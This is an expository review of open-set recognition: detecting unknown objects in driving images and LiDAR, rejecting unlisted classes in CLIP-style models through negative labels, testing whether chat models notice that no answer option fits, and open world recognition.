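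The comparison on DBPedia is also uncertain because two papers report different results for HolUE. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, adapted HolUE to text so that it accounts for both vague wording and overlap between known topics. They reported a ratio of 0.85 for HolUE on DBPedia, compared with 0.19 for a score based on text quality alone. The later MPRisk paper gives nearly the same figure for the text-quality score, 0.18, but only 0.52 for HolUE. If the earlier figure is right, HolUE did better on DBPedia than MPRisk, which reached 0.72.

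## Can driving systems notice objects they were never taught?

An image from a car's front camera may show road, parked cars, pedestrians and a fallen crate. Rejecting the whole image would not help, because the driving system must locate both the crate and the clear road. Driving systems therefore classify parts of an image. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, while an object detector draws a box around each object and labels it.

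Many segmentation networks for driving train on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from European cities with 19 classes, including road, building, car and person. The network must assign one of these classes to every pixel, so it labels the crate "road" or something else on the list. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading network of the time confidently labelled "person".

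To catch such mistakes, the system computes a score as well as a label for each pixel. Researchers in this field normally use an anomaly score, which, unlike a rejection score, is high for unknown objects.

### Three sets of test images

Research cars seldom come across unknown objects in the road, so for *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) placed 37 kinds of object, including a pallet and a football, in 13 street settings. They recorded 112 video sequences with a pair of cameras and labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. Nine of the objects appear only in the test sequences.

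For Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues cut dogs, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects out of ordinary photographs and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes. A network could do well on such images by detecting the pasting, so they also included real photographs from Lost and Found. They left out the sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes contains both. They keep most of the test images secret so that nobody can train on the objects in them.

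In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) built two test sets from real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web with 26 kinds of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. An object counts as unknown if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 kinds of obstacle, including stuffed toys and tree stumps, and only the road area is scored. Anything on the road that blocks the way is an obstacle, known or not, so there is no need to decide whether a rickshaw, for example, is a kind of car.

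The objects differ greatly in size between datasets. The average object covers 4.12% of the image in RoadAnomaly21, but only 0.10% in RoadObstacle21, 0.13% in the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, and 0.08% in the original Lost and Found test set after Chan and colleagues removed people and bicycles.

### How a method can miss the crate and score 99%

The main pixel score is average precision, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the system flags. The second score is the false positive rate at 95% true positives. Unknown pixels are now the positives, so this is the share of known pixels that the system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels.

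Suppose a road takes up 400,000 pixels of an image. With the camera used for Lost and Found, an armchair 15 metres away might cover 9,900 pixels, and a crate 30 cm wide and 69 metres away would cover about 100. Suppose also that a method gives every armchair pixel a higher anomaly score than any road pixel, but gives every crate pixel a lower score than any road pixel. Its average precision is still 0.99, and its false positive rate at 95% true positives is still zero, because the armchair makes up 99% of the unknown pixels.

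Chan and colleagues therefore also count objects. For each real object, they divide the number of pixels it shares with the flagged regions touching it by the number of pixels that either covers. (They leave out flagged pixels that correctly cover another object.) The object counts as found if this ratio is above a limit. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if the share of it that lies on real objects is no higher than the same limit. The score is then

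F = 2 × found objects ÷ (2 × found objects + missed objects + false alarms)

averaged over limits from 0.25 to 0.75. In the example, the system finds the armchair and misses the crate, so F is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If its threshold also flags three small patches of bare road, F falls to 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The two pixel scores stay the same, because the ranking of the pixels has not changed.

Real methods show the same gap. The best one that Chan and colleagues tested on RoadObstacle21 had an average precision of 85.1% and a false positive rate of 0.8%, but even with the most lenient limit, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and raised 151 false alarms. These counts are somewhat optimistic because the standard procedure picks the threshold that gives the best pixel F-measure on the test images themselves.

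### Scoring each pixel alone

The simplest approach applies a score used for whole images, such as the highest logit, to each pixel. This takes almost no extra computation, but wet asphalt or a distant kerb can have low logits, just as a crate can. Softmax probability is also low along the border between two known classes, where the pixels are ambiguous.

On RoadAnomaly21, softmax probability had an average precision of 28.0%, and it flagged 72% of the known pixels when set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Chan and colleagues concluded that methods designed for classifying whole images do not work well for this task.

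### Repainting the street

Re-synthesis looks for places where the predicted labels fail to explain the photograph:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. A generative network paints a new street scene from those labels.
3. Another network compares the painting with the photograph and gives a high anomaly score where they differ in content.

If the first network labels the crate "road", the second paints asphalt in its place, and the crate shows up as a difference between the painting and the photograph. The second network has only the labels, so it can't reproduce the crate the way an autoencoder might copy it from the compressed photograph. The comparison is difficult because the painted cars and buildings never match the real ones exactly, and the third network has to ignore those differences.

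A related method, road inpainting, erases a patch of road and fills it in from the surroundings. On RoadObstacle21, inpainting had a higher average precision than re-synthesis (52.6% against 37.2%) and a higher object score (40.2% against 9.5%), but also a higher false positive rate (47.1% against 4.7%).

### Training on pasted-in objects

Engineers can also paste objects from everyday photographs into street scenes and train the network to give those objects high anomaly scores. The best method of 2021, maximised entropy, similarly used outside data to apply outlier exposure to each pixel.

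Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that networks trained on pasted-in objects learn to detect unusual textures. A traffic cone is ordinary at the roadside but a hazard in the middle of a lane, and its texture is equally familiar in both places. They therefore cut background objects out of Cityscapes images and moved them onto the road, producing more than 6,000 training images. Adding these to two existing sets of training images raised average precision from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, a smaller predecessor of RoadAnomaly21. Part of the gain may come from having more data.

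### Regions that no known class claims

Newer segmentation networks output a set of masks instead of classifying each pixel separately. Each mask has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, which indicates how strongly it covers that pixel, and a list of class probabilities for the mask as a whole. The support for a class at a pixel is

support = Σ (mask value at the pixel × probability that the mask shows the class)

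summed over all masks. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest support for any class.

On clear road, a mask with a value of 0.98 and a 0.99 probability of being "road" gives a support of 0.97, so the anomaly score is 0.03. On the crate, the road mask might fall to 0.08 and a nearby car's mask to 0.05. The highest support is then about 0.08, so the anomaly score is 0.92. Because a mask tends to cover or leave out a whole object, scoring with masks produces fewer scattered false alarms than scoring pixels one at a time. The approach fails if the road mask spreads over the crate, as it easily might when the crate is only ten pixels wide.

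LARAD starts from this score and adds a second set of masks for unknown objects, which can draw only on areas where the score is above 0.1. The original network stays frozen, so it labels the known classes as well as before.

### Better scores, and what they hide

The table lists results on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets. Each cell gives average precision and then the false positive rate, both in percent.

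| Year | Method | Approach | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Softmax probability | Single pixels | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| 2021 | Re-synthesis | Repainted scene | 52.3 / 25.9 | 37.2 / 4.7 |
| 2021 | Maximised entropy | Outside training data | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| 2023 | RbA | Masks | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| 2024 | UNO | Masks | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
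| 2025 | UEM | Known and outlier densities compared | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| July 2026 | LARAD | Masks, objects moved onto the road | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |
| September 2026 | SAFe | Density and object outlines | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |

The last row comes from *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026). Their system estimates how common each location's features are among the known classes, using large networks that had already learned general image features without labels. It then averages the resulting anomaly scores within object outlines drawn by SAM3, a general segmentation model. Finally, it uses SAM3 to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and sets the anomaly score in those areas to the minimum.

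Pixel scores have improved little since 2024, and the differences between the leading methods are small. The scores that different papers report for a single method can vary by more. For example, Delić and colleagues list RbA at 94.5% and 95.1% average precision, a few points higher than Mu and colleagues do.

The scores are much lower when the system has to outline individual objects. On a version of the obstacle test with a separate label for each object, SAFe's average precision was 41.7%, or 66.7% when an outline had to overlap the object by only half. SAFe still beat the earlier methods listed, the best of which reached 27.2% and 46.5%.

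Small real obstacles also remain harder to detect than pasted ones. LARAD's average precision was 98.0% on pasted Fishyscapes objects but 77.8% on the Lost and Found images, where it had to flag 11.6% of the known pixels to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which helps less with tiny, isolated objects. On the same images, using SAM3 in SAFe raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3% but also raised the false positive rate from 2.5% to 11.0%. SAM3 may have included some small obstacles as part of the road, which would have given them the minimum anomaly score.

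A change of location can matter even more. Delić and colleagues also took methods trained on Cityscapes and tested them on ISSU, a larger driving dataset. On one set of ISSU road obstacles, RbA had to flag 87.9% of the known pixels to catch 95% of the unknown ones, compared with 0.1% on RoadObstacle21. SAFe had to flag only 4.8% on the same set. But when unknown objects could be anywhere in the scene, it had to flag 17% to 20%, compared with 4.1% on RoadAnomaly21. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) had already criticised earlier benchmarks for relying on synthetic objects and on city scenes like those in Cityscapes.

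### Why detectors learn to ignore unknown objects

An object detector examines many regions of an image and has to reject most of them, because they show only road, sky or part of a wall. Many detectors have a "background" class for this purpose. A detector can therefore fail on an unknown object in two ways, by giving it a known label or by treating it as background and drawing no box.

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, studied the first error. They show a detector trained on 20 classes, none of them elephants, that labelled elephants "cow" and "horse" with scores above 0.9. Their measure, wilderness impact, is the proportional loss of precision caused by unknown objects:

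wilderness impact = (precision without unknown objects ÷ precision with them) − 1

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on images that contain only known objects, and 90 are right. On additional images of unknown objects, it draws 20 more boxes with known labels. Precision falls from 0.90 to 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75, so the wilderness impact is 0.2. Researchers often also report the absolute open-set error, a measure from earlier work by Miller and colleagues. It counts the unknown objects that receive a known label, so it is 20 here if each of the 20 boxes surrounds a different object. Doubling the number of test images would roughly double the count, so it is useful only for comparing detectors on the same images.

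*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) points out that a detector that ignores every crate scores a perfect zero on both measures, because they measure only the detection of known objects. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) therefore also reports recall for unknown objects, the share of them that the detector finds.

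Ordinary training lowers that recall. If a training photograph shows a car beside a crate and annotators have drawn a box only around the car, the crate counts as background. The detector learns not to detect crates or any other unlabelled object in the training images. This reduces false labels, which helps someone searching photographs for cars, but it is dangerous when a crate is in the road.

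One remedy is to estimate objectness, the likelihood that a box fits tightly around some object, whatever its class. High objectness with low scores for all the known classes suggests an unknown object. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, estimate objectness from a hidden layer of an existing detector, using a few hundred images and minutes of training. They also had to relabel their test images, raising the number of marked unknown objects from 433 to 1,853, because many correct detections would otherwise have had no box to match.

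Even with complete labelling, it is unclear what should count as an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* asks whether a car's tyres are separate objects. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) narrows the task to unknown members of a broad group, such as animals or vehicles. That makes the tests clearer but leaves out objects that belong to no such group, such as a crate.

### What depth measurements add

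A crate sticks up from the road whatever its class, so a system that measures depth could detect it without recognising it. Pinggera and colleagues did this with two cameras. For each small patch of the image, they tested whether the two views matched better when the patch was treated as nearly flat road or as an upright surface. Their method could detect obstacles 5 cm high at 20 metres. But with an average of three false detections per frame, it covered only about 40% of the typical obstacle's area, and it missed a low piece of timber.

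LiDAR measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses, and it works at night. But its points are sparse, especially at long range, and dark or shiny materials may return few of them. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested LiDAR on 52 real driving scenes recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The unknown objects included ladders, chairs and shopping carts. The researchers placed some by the road and came across others during normal driving.

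The best method, LIDO, had an AUROC of 91.7%. When set to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also flagged 32.7% of the other points. The test scans average about 300 unknown points each. In a scan with 100,000 known points, LIDO would correctly flag about 285 points and wrongly flag about 32,700, so fewer than 1% of the flagged points would be on unknown objects.

How well ordinary scores worked depended heavily on the network. The highest logit had an AUROC of 76.4% with one LiDAR network and 34.6% with another, which is worse than guessing. Adding camera images improved recognition of known classes in familiar conditions, but it did not consistently improve detection of unknown objects. In one pair of networks, it lowered AUROC for all five scores tested. Yan and colleagues suggest that features learned for recognising known classes do not necessarily keep unknown objects separate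 from those classes.

### From a flagged pixel to the brakes

These tests use recorded images and scans, and most score each frame separately. A car has many frames in which to notice a crate, and combining them could remove false alarms that last only one frame. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to combine frames by inserting about 670 computer models of objects into real driving videos from five cameras. Each object stays in one place as the car moves, and a system must recognise it as the same object over time and across cameras. In these tests, current methods had substantial difficulty locating and tracking unknown objects.

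Processing time also matters. At 100 km/h, a car reaches the crate 69 metres ahead in about 2.5 seconds. If braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 55 metres to stop. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds per image, during which the car travels 2 metres, so the car could stop in time if LARAD detected the crate in the first image. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds, during which the car would travel 214 metres. The two teams used different graphics cards, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 video benchmark with measures that account for delay, but the usual rankings do not consider delay.

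An engineer would learn more from the number of false alarms per kilometre than from the false positive rate per pixel. The best method of 2021 raised 151 false alarms on 327 images. At ten images per second and 100 km/h, that would be about 166 per kilometre. This figure is rough because consecutive frames repeat many of the same mistakes and the test images show unusually difficult roads. Still, a car that braked for even one false alarm per kilometre would be unusable, and drivers behind it could run into it.

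None of the driving tests described here connects the detector to a car's brakes or compares it with crash records, so they cannot show how many collisions it would prevent. An anomaly score also doesn't indicate what the car should do. A plastic bag and a concrete block may both fit none of the known classes, but the car can drive over the bag and must stop for the block. Pinggera and colleagues used height as a simple guide, treating objects under 5 cm high as harmless and excluding them from their results.

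## Do models that match images to any text still face unknown classes?

The driving networks label everything with the 19 classes from their training. A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, instead takes its list of class names at test time. If crates are a problem, an engineer can add the word "crate" to the list without retraining the model, but any class missing from the list is still unknown.

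### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP, the best known of these models, learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training made the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. CLIP classifies a picture in three steps:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector.
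2. The text encoder turns each name in the query set, the list of class names supplied by the user, into a vector. The name usually goes into a phrase such as "a photo of a horse".
3. CLIP measures the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector, and returns the name with the highest similarity.

The similarities cover a narrow range, typically about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one, so researchers often multiply them by 100 before applying softmax. Suppose the query set is "cat", "dog" and "horse", and a picture of a zebra has similarities of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.24. The logits are then 19, 20 and 24, and "horse" gets a probability of 0.98. If the user adds "zebra", with a similarity of 0.31, it gets a probability of 0.999.

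CLIP can recognise a zebra only if "zebra" is in its query set, the finite list of class names it is given. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that this list brings back the closed-set assumption. For these models, they define an unknown class as one that is missing from the query set, whether or not the training data included it. If the list contains only cats, dogs and horses, a zebra belongs to an unknown class even if the model was trained on thousands of zebras.

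### Testing each image twice

Miller and colleagues tested six such classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They first gave each model all 1,000 class names and recorded its correct answers. Then they removed each image's true class from the list and tested the image again with the other 999 names. Any answer in the second test was wrong, so the model should have rejected every image.

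The table gives results for the best of up to three scores: the highest softmax probability, the highest similarity, and entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. The last two columns use a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers. The final column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC | Accepted answers that are right | Images accepted with their class missing |
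|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 80.2 | 46% | 69% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 80.5 | 47% | 69% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0 | 48% | 67% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 81.0 | 52% | 66% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 84.3 | 56% | 57% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 85.4 | 58% | 53% |

At a stricter threshold, where 95% of accepted answers are right, models keep at most about 11% of their correct answers. CLIP keeps about 3%, or 1,050 answers, and accepts at most about 55 of the 50,000 images whose class is missing.

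These precision figures depend on the share of images that are unknown. Here it is half, because each image appears once with its class listed and once without. If only a tenth were unknown, the same thresholds would give a precision of about 89% for CLIP and 93% for LanguageBind, but the models would still accept 53% to 69% of the unknown images. These precision estimates exclude mistakes between listed classes, which are common.

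Some of the supposed errors are probably correct answers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 31,250 images from the same validation set, marking every listed object in each picture. Its counts imply that 44% of the images still have at least one correct label after the original is removed. For example, if a picture shows a T-shirt and sunglasses and the test removes "sunglasses", the answer "T-shirt" counts as an error. ImageNet also has near-duplicate classes, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop".

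Miller and colleagues ran the same kind of test on seven object detectors that accept any class names, using 4,952 photographs of everyday scenes. When the detectors kept 95% of their correct boxes, between 6% and 22% of the boxes they accepted were correct. The ratio of false to correct boxes matters even more here because detectors draw many boxes. One detector, ViLD, drew 300 false boxes per image in the second test, or 93 for each correct box in the first. It rejected about 89% of the false boxes, but only 8% of all the boxes it accepted were correct. The detectors did better than the classifiers at high precision, keeping 16% to 49% of their correct boxes when 95% of accepted boxes had to be correct.

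As with ordinary networks, the more accurate classifiers were generally better at rejection. Miller and colleagues measured rejection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which favours accurate models because they contribute more correct answers. AUROC doesn't have this bias, but it also tends to rise with accuracy in the table, although SigLIP only equals the much less accurate ALIGN. Detectors showed no clear relation between accuracy and rejection. ViLD was the best at detecting listed objects but had the smallest area under the curve. The number of false boxes doesn't fully explain this, because another detector, OV-DETR, drew just as many but had a much larger area (75.8 against 62.2).

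### Longer lists and nonsense words

Adding classes to the list leaves fewer classes unknown, but it can make a model perform worse. When Miller and colleagues extended the ImageNet list with related classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, both accuracy and rejection got worse as the list grew.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured how adding class names affects accuracy on images whose true class stays on the list. One version of CLIP correctly labelled 81.2% of insect pictures when choosing among five insects. Its accuracy fell to 57.0% when the other 95 classes of CIFAR-100 were added. Accuracy on pictures of flowers hardly changed. Ren and colleagues attribute the losses to text vectors that lie close together, so a new name can easily score slightly higher than the right one. Adding three deliberately chosen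 names was enough to cause a severe drop in accuracy.

Another remedy is to add negative labels, which are names included only to match unknown images. The system rejects any image that is most similar to one of them. Miller and colleagues tried random strings of letters, such as "braxl". With 2,500 of these, ImageBind's errors on images with a missing class fell from 50,000 to 22,872, but its closed-set accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. The loss of accuracy was still worthwhile by one measure, because precision at the threshold that keeps 95% of the remaining correct answers rose from 53% to 66%. CLIP gained less. Its errors fell to 35,092, but its precision rose only from 46% to 50%, and its accuracy fell by about five points. For some models, the strings mostly caught low-scoring errors that a threshold could have removed anyway.

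Replacing the words with random vectors produced a more extreme result. With 100 random vectors, the detector Detic made no open-set errors and scored a perfect 100 on every open-set measure, but it correctly found only 371 objects, down from 14,670.

### Choosing better negative labels

NegLabel, introduced by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, chooses real words that are unlike the known classes. It measures the distance between each noun or adjective in WordNet and every known class name, using CLIP's text vectors. It ranks the words by a distance near the low end of each word's range, the 5th percentile, so that one odd class name doesn't decide the ranking. The 10,000 highest-ranked words become the negative labels. The rejection score for an image is

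score = Σ e^(100 × similarity to known name) ÷ (Σ e^(100 × similarity to known name) + Σ e^(100 × similarity to negative label))

Suppose "striped" is the only negative label, with a similarity of 0.26 to the zebra. With the three known names from before, the zebra's score is about 0.12, even though the softmax probability of "horse" over the known classes is 0.98. A horse with similarities of 0.30 to "horse" and 0.18 to "striped" scores almost 1. Because the score adds up all the known names, an image that matches two dog breeds about equally well can still score high. In practice, NegLabel divides the negative labels into 100 groups, computes a score with each, and averages the results to limit the effect of accidental matches.

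Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many negative labels by counting matches. Suppose each label matches a known image with a probability of 1% and an unknown image with a probability of 2%, independently of the other labels. With 100 labels, the expected counts are 1 and 2, with standard deviations of about 1 and 1.4, so the two ranges overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the ranges hardly overlap. Real labels are not independent, and a longer list includes words closer to the known classes. On ImageNet, when the method accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted 36% of unknown images with 1,000 labels, 25% with 10,000 and 32% with 50,000. With 10,000 labels chosen at random, it accepted 35%.

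CLIPN, described by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, learns negation instead. They found that CLIP does not reliably match pictures with phrases such as "a photo without a dog". CLIPN adds a second text encoder, copied from CLIP's and then trained on negated captions. It is trained to match each picture with the negated captions of other pictures but not with its own. At test time, CLIPN finds the most probable known class, say "horse", and compares the image with both "a photo of a horse" and the learned "no horse" phrase. The simpler of its two decision rules rejects the image if the "no" phrase matches better, so the user doesn't have to set a threshold.

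Later methods mostly build on NegLabel. CSP enlarges the pool of words, and AdaNeg stores examples from the test images it has already processed. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for words wrongly treated as negative. It models WordNet as a mixture of words related and unrelated to the known classes. It approximates the related words by adding a little noise to the vectors of the known class names, then subtracts their estimated contribution from the average over WordNet.

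InterNeg, introduced in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compares candidate words with images of the known classes rather than with the class names, because CLIP was trained to compare images with text, not text with text. It also turns test images that it confidently rejects into new negative labels.

The table shows the percentage of unknown images accepted when ImageNet is the known data and the threshold accepts 95% of known images. The first column averages four older test sets, and the others use OpenOOD's far and near sets.

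| Method | Four older sets | Far sets | Near sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (highest softmax probability) | 43.9 | 68.5 | 79.0 |
| CLIPN | 31.1 | – | – |
| NegLabel | 25.4 | 23.7 | 69.5 |
| CSP | 17.5 | – | – |
| AdaNeg | 18.9 | 17.3 | 67.5 |
| Peng and colleagues | 22.4 | – | – |
| InterNeg | 14.0 | 17.0 | 65.4 |

Negative labels help a great deal with distant classes but much less with similar ones. The four older sets include the heavily contaminated Places images, so small differences in the first column mean little. The CLIPN figure is also uncertain, because *COOkeD* (2025) could not reproduce that method's results.

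InterNeg also uses more information than the simpler methods, including 16 images of each known class and the test images, which account for most of its gain. Better word selection alone lowered the first figure from 25.4% to 24.1%, and adding labels made from rejected images lowered it to 14.0%. The method would presumably gain less where unknown inputs are rare or seldom resemble one another.

A larger model doesn't remove the difficulty with similar classes. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that a much larger version of CLIP, scored by its highest logit, accepted 58% of the images in Bitterwolf and colleagues' checked set, compared with 17% for the ImageNet classifier EVA02-L with its best scoring method.

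### Why the best method changes with the list

Most of these comparisons use ImageNet as the known data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods using each of 17 datasets in turn as the known data. Each method accepted more than 80% of unknown images on at least one dataset. The share of unknown images that NegLabel accepted was 13 percentage points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 7 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38 points higher on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

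NegLabel chose almost the same words each time, and about 90% or more of them were also on its ImageNet list. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that WordNet's vocabulary is suited to telling ImageNet photographs from other photographs, but not to every other task of this kind. *COOkeD* similarly reports that NegLabel was often worse than MCM on datasets of textures and satellite images, especially at rejecting similar classes.

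The simpler scores vary because softmax uses only the differences between similarities, which De la Jara and colleagues call sharpness, not their overall level. With 200 bird species as the known classes, level separated known from unknown images almost perfectly, and the highest logit accepted 2% of unknown images against 23% for MCM. On ImageNet, sharpness was more useful. Their method ranks each image against a set of known images by level, sharpness and an existing method's score, then uses the lowest of the three ranks, so an image must do reasonably well on all three. Using it with MCM reduced the share of unknown images accepted from 42.6% to 30.5%, averaged over groups of datasets. It needs unlabelled images of the known classes, but none of unknown classes.

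### Chat models and the missing answer

A chat model that accepts images, such as GPT-4o, writes its answer as text, so it can answer "zebra" or "none of these" even if the user offers only "cat", "dog" and "horse". Researchers test whether models do this by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions about images. Miyai and colleagues introduced such tests in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2025) and found that models overwhelmingly chose one of the wrong options.

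In June 2026, Wang, Lin and colleagues extended the idea to video in *When No Answer Is Correct*. They removed the right answer from each question's options, then asked the question in three ways. The first added "None of the above" as an option. The second asked for an open-ended answer and told the model it could respond that no option was correct. The third asked the model to choose, with no hint that the answer was missing. For two collections of questions about videos, Video-MME and EgoSchema, the table gives the percentage of questions on which each model recognised that no option fitted, alongside its accuracy on the original questions.

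| Questions | Model | Original accuracy | "None of the above" offered | Open-ended | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9 | 33.9 | 43.6 | 2.4 |
| Video-MME | Qwen3-VL | 67.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 0.7 |
| Video-MME | InternVL3.5 | 65.3 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Video-MME | Qwen2.5-Omni | 63.7 | 19.9 | 61.7 | 0.0 |
| EgoSchema | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 60.6 | 52.6 | 1.4 |
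| EgoSchema | GPT-4o | 65.6 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 1.0 |

Eight of the eleven models tested on Video-MME questions picked "None of the above" less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among four options. The near-zero rates without a hint are less surprising, because the models had instructions to select one of the options. A model can follow that instruction and still have enough information to determine that no option fits.

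Giving the models more frames from each video made them more accurate on the original questions but worse at detecting a missing answer. For Gemma 3, increasing the frames from 8 to 16 lowered the open-ended rate from 24.5% to 18.4%. Repeating the last of the 8 frames eight more times lowered it only to 23.3%, so the extra visual content seems to matter more than the length of the input.

Asking the model to check each option step by step helped much more. Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 17.4% to 48.2% with "None of the above" and from 16.2% to 49.9% with open-ended answers. Without a hint, it rose only to 4.4%. The model's accuracy on the original questions fell by three points, and its multiple-choice responses grew from about 8 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 1,000.

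The newest models in this study are from the Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 generations, well behind the leading models of late 2026. Because step-by-step checking helped so much, newer models that reason at length before answering may do considerably better, but these results don't show how much better.

### Closed lists and free answers

Kisel and colleagues tested chat models as ordinary image classifiers. In one version, the prompt listed all 1,000 ImageNet class names and told the model to choose one. In another, the model named the object freely, and a text encoder matched its answer to the nearest class name. The researchers also used this matching to assign a class to answers from the first version that were not on the list. The table shows the percentage of relabelled images each model classified correctly, followed by the percentage of its answers that were not on the list despite its instructions.

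| Model | Closed list | Closed list with matching | Free answer with matching | Off-list answers, all images | Off-list answers, no listed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 5.3 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 26.8 | 42.5 |

Free answers were more accurate for two models and less accurate for the other two. The length of the list also affected accuracy. On a sample of 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o chose correctly 99.6% of the time from four options when the wrong ones were random, 90.7% when they were easily confused with the right answer, and 74.7% when the list included all 1,000 names.

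The last column covers 1,345 images in which the annotators found none of the ImageNet classes, so it amounts to a small open-set test. If a system treated every off-list answer from GPT-4o as a rejection, it would accept about 95% of the images that show a listed class and 84% of those that do not. This is a poor rejection rule, though nobody had told the model it could refuse. Off-list answers can also be different names for a listed class.

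The accuracy figures don't measure rejection, because Kisel and colleagues counted any answer on those 1,345 images as correct. Matching free answers to a fixed list can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If a chat model writes "zebra" and the list contains only cats, dogs and horses, the nearest name is probably "horse". A system that uses free answers would need to reject those too far from every listed name, which again requires a threshold.

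Personal assistants face a similar problem with individual objects. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat assistant that remembers a user's belongings and pets. When a cat appears in a new picture, the assistant must decide whether it has already stored that cat. If it mistakes a new cat for a stored one, it adds false information to the stored cat's entry. If it fails to recognize a stored cat, that cat's history is split between two entries. The system compares the picture and conversation with its stored entries, giving more weight to recent ones because appearances change. The chat model then chooses between the closest matches and "new".

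## What happens after an input has been rejected?

A system that rejects a zebra has avoided a mistake, but it still can't recognise the next one. If zebras matter to its users, somebody has to notice them among the rejected pictures and add them to the classifier. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult called this task open world recognition and defined a solution by three parts:

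1. a classifier that labels the known classes, rejects everything else and limits open space risk;
2. a labelling process that assigns classes to the rejected inputs;
3. a learning step that adds those classes to the classifier at low cost.

The cycle then repeats with a longer list of known classes. The third part mattered because training a deep network on 1,000 ImageNet classes took five or six days at the time.

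### Adding a class by taking an average

A nearest class mean classifier stores the average feature vector of each class and gives an input the label of the closest average. Adding a class takes only one more average, but the classifier never rejects anything. Bendale and Boult's nearest non-outlier algorithm adds a distance limit, τ. Its score for class i is

score = c × (1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖ ÷ τ)

where x is the input's feature vector, μᵢ is the class mean, and W is a transformation that the system learns from an initial set of classes and then keeps fixed. The system chooses the class with the highest score, or rejects the input if no score is above zero, which means that every class mean is at least τ away.

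The constant c is 1 divided by the volume of a ball of radius τ. Bendale and Boult include it to make the score integrate to 1, as a probability density should, but the score falls towards the edge of the ball, so in m dimensions the integral is 1/(m + 1). This doesn't affect any decision, because c is the same for every class.

If the rejection threshold τ is 8, the system rejects a zebra that is 10 units from the horse mean and farther from the others, but classifies a zebra 6 units away as a horse. Once people have labelled some of the rejected zebras, the system averages the features of those zebras and stores the result as a new class.

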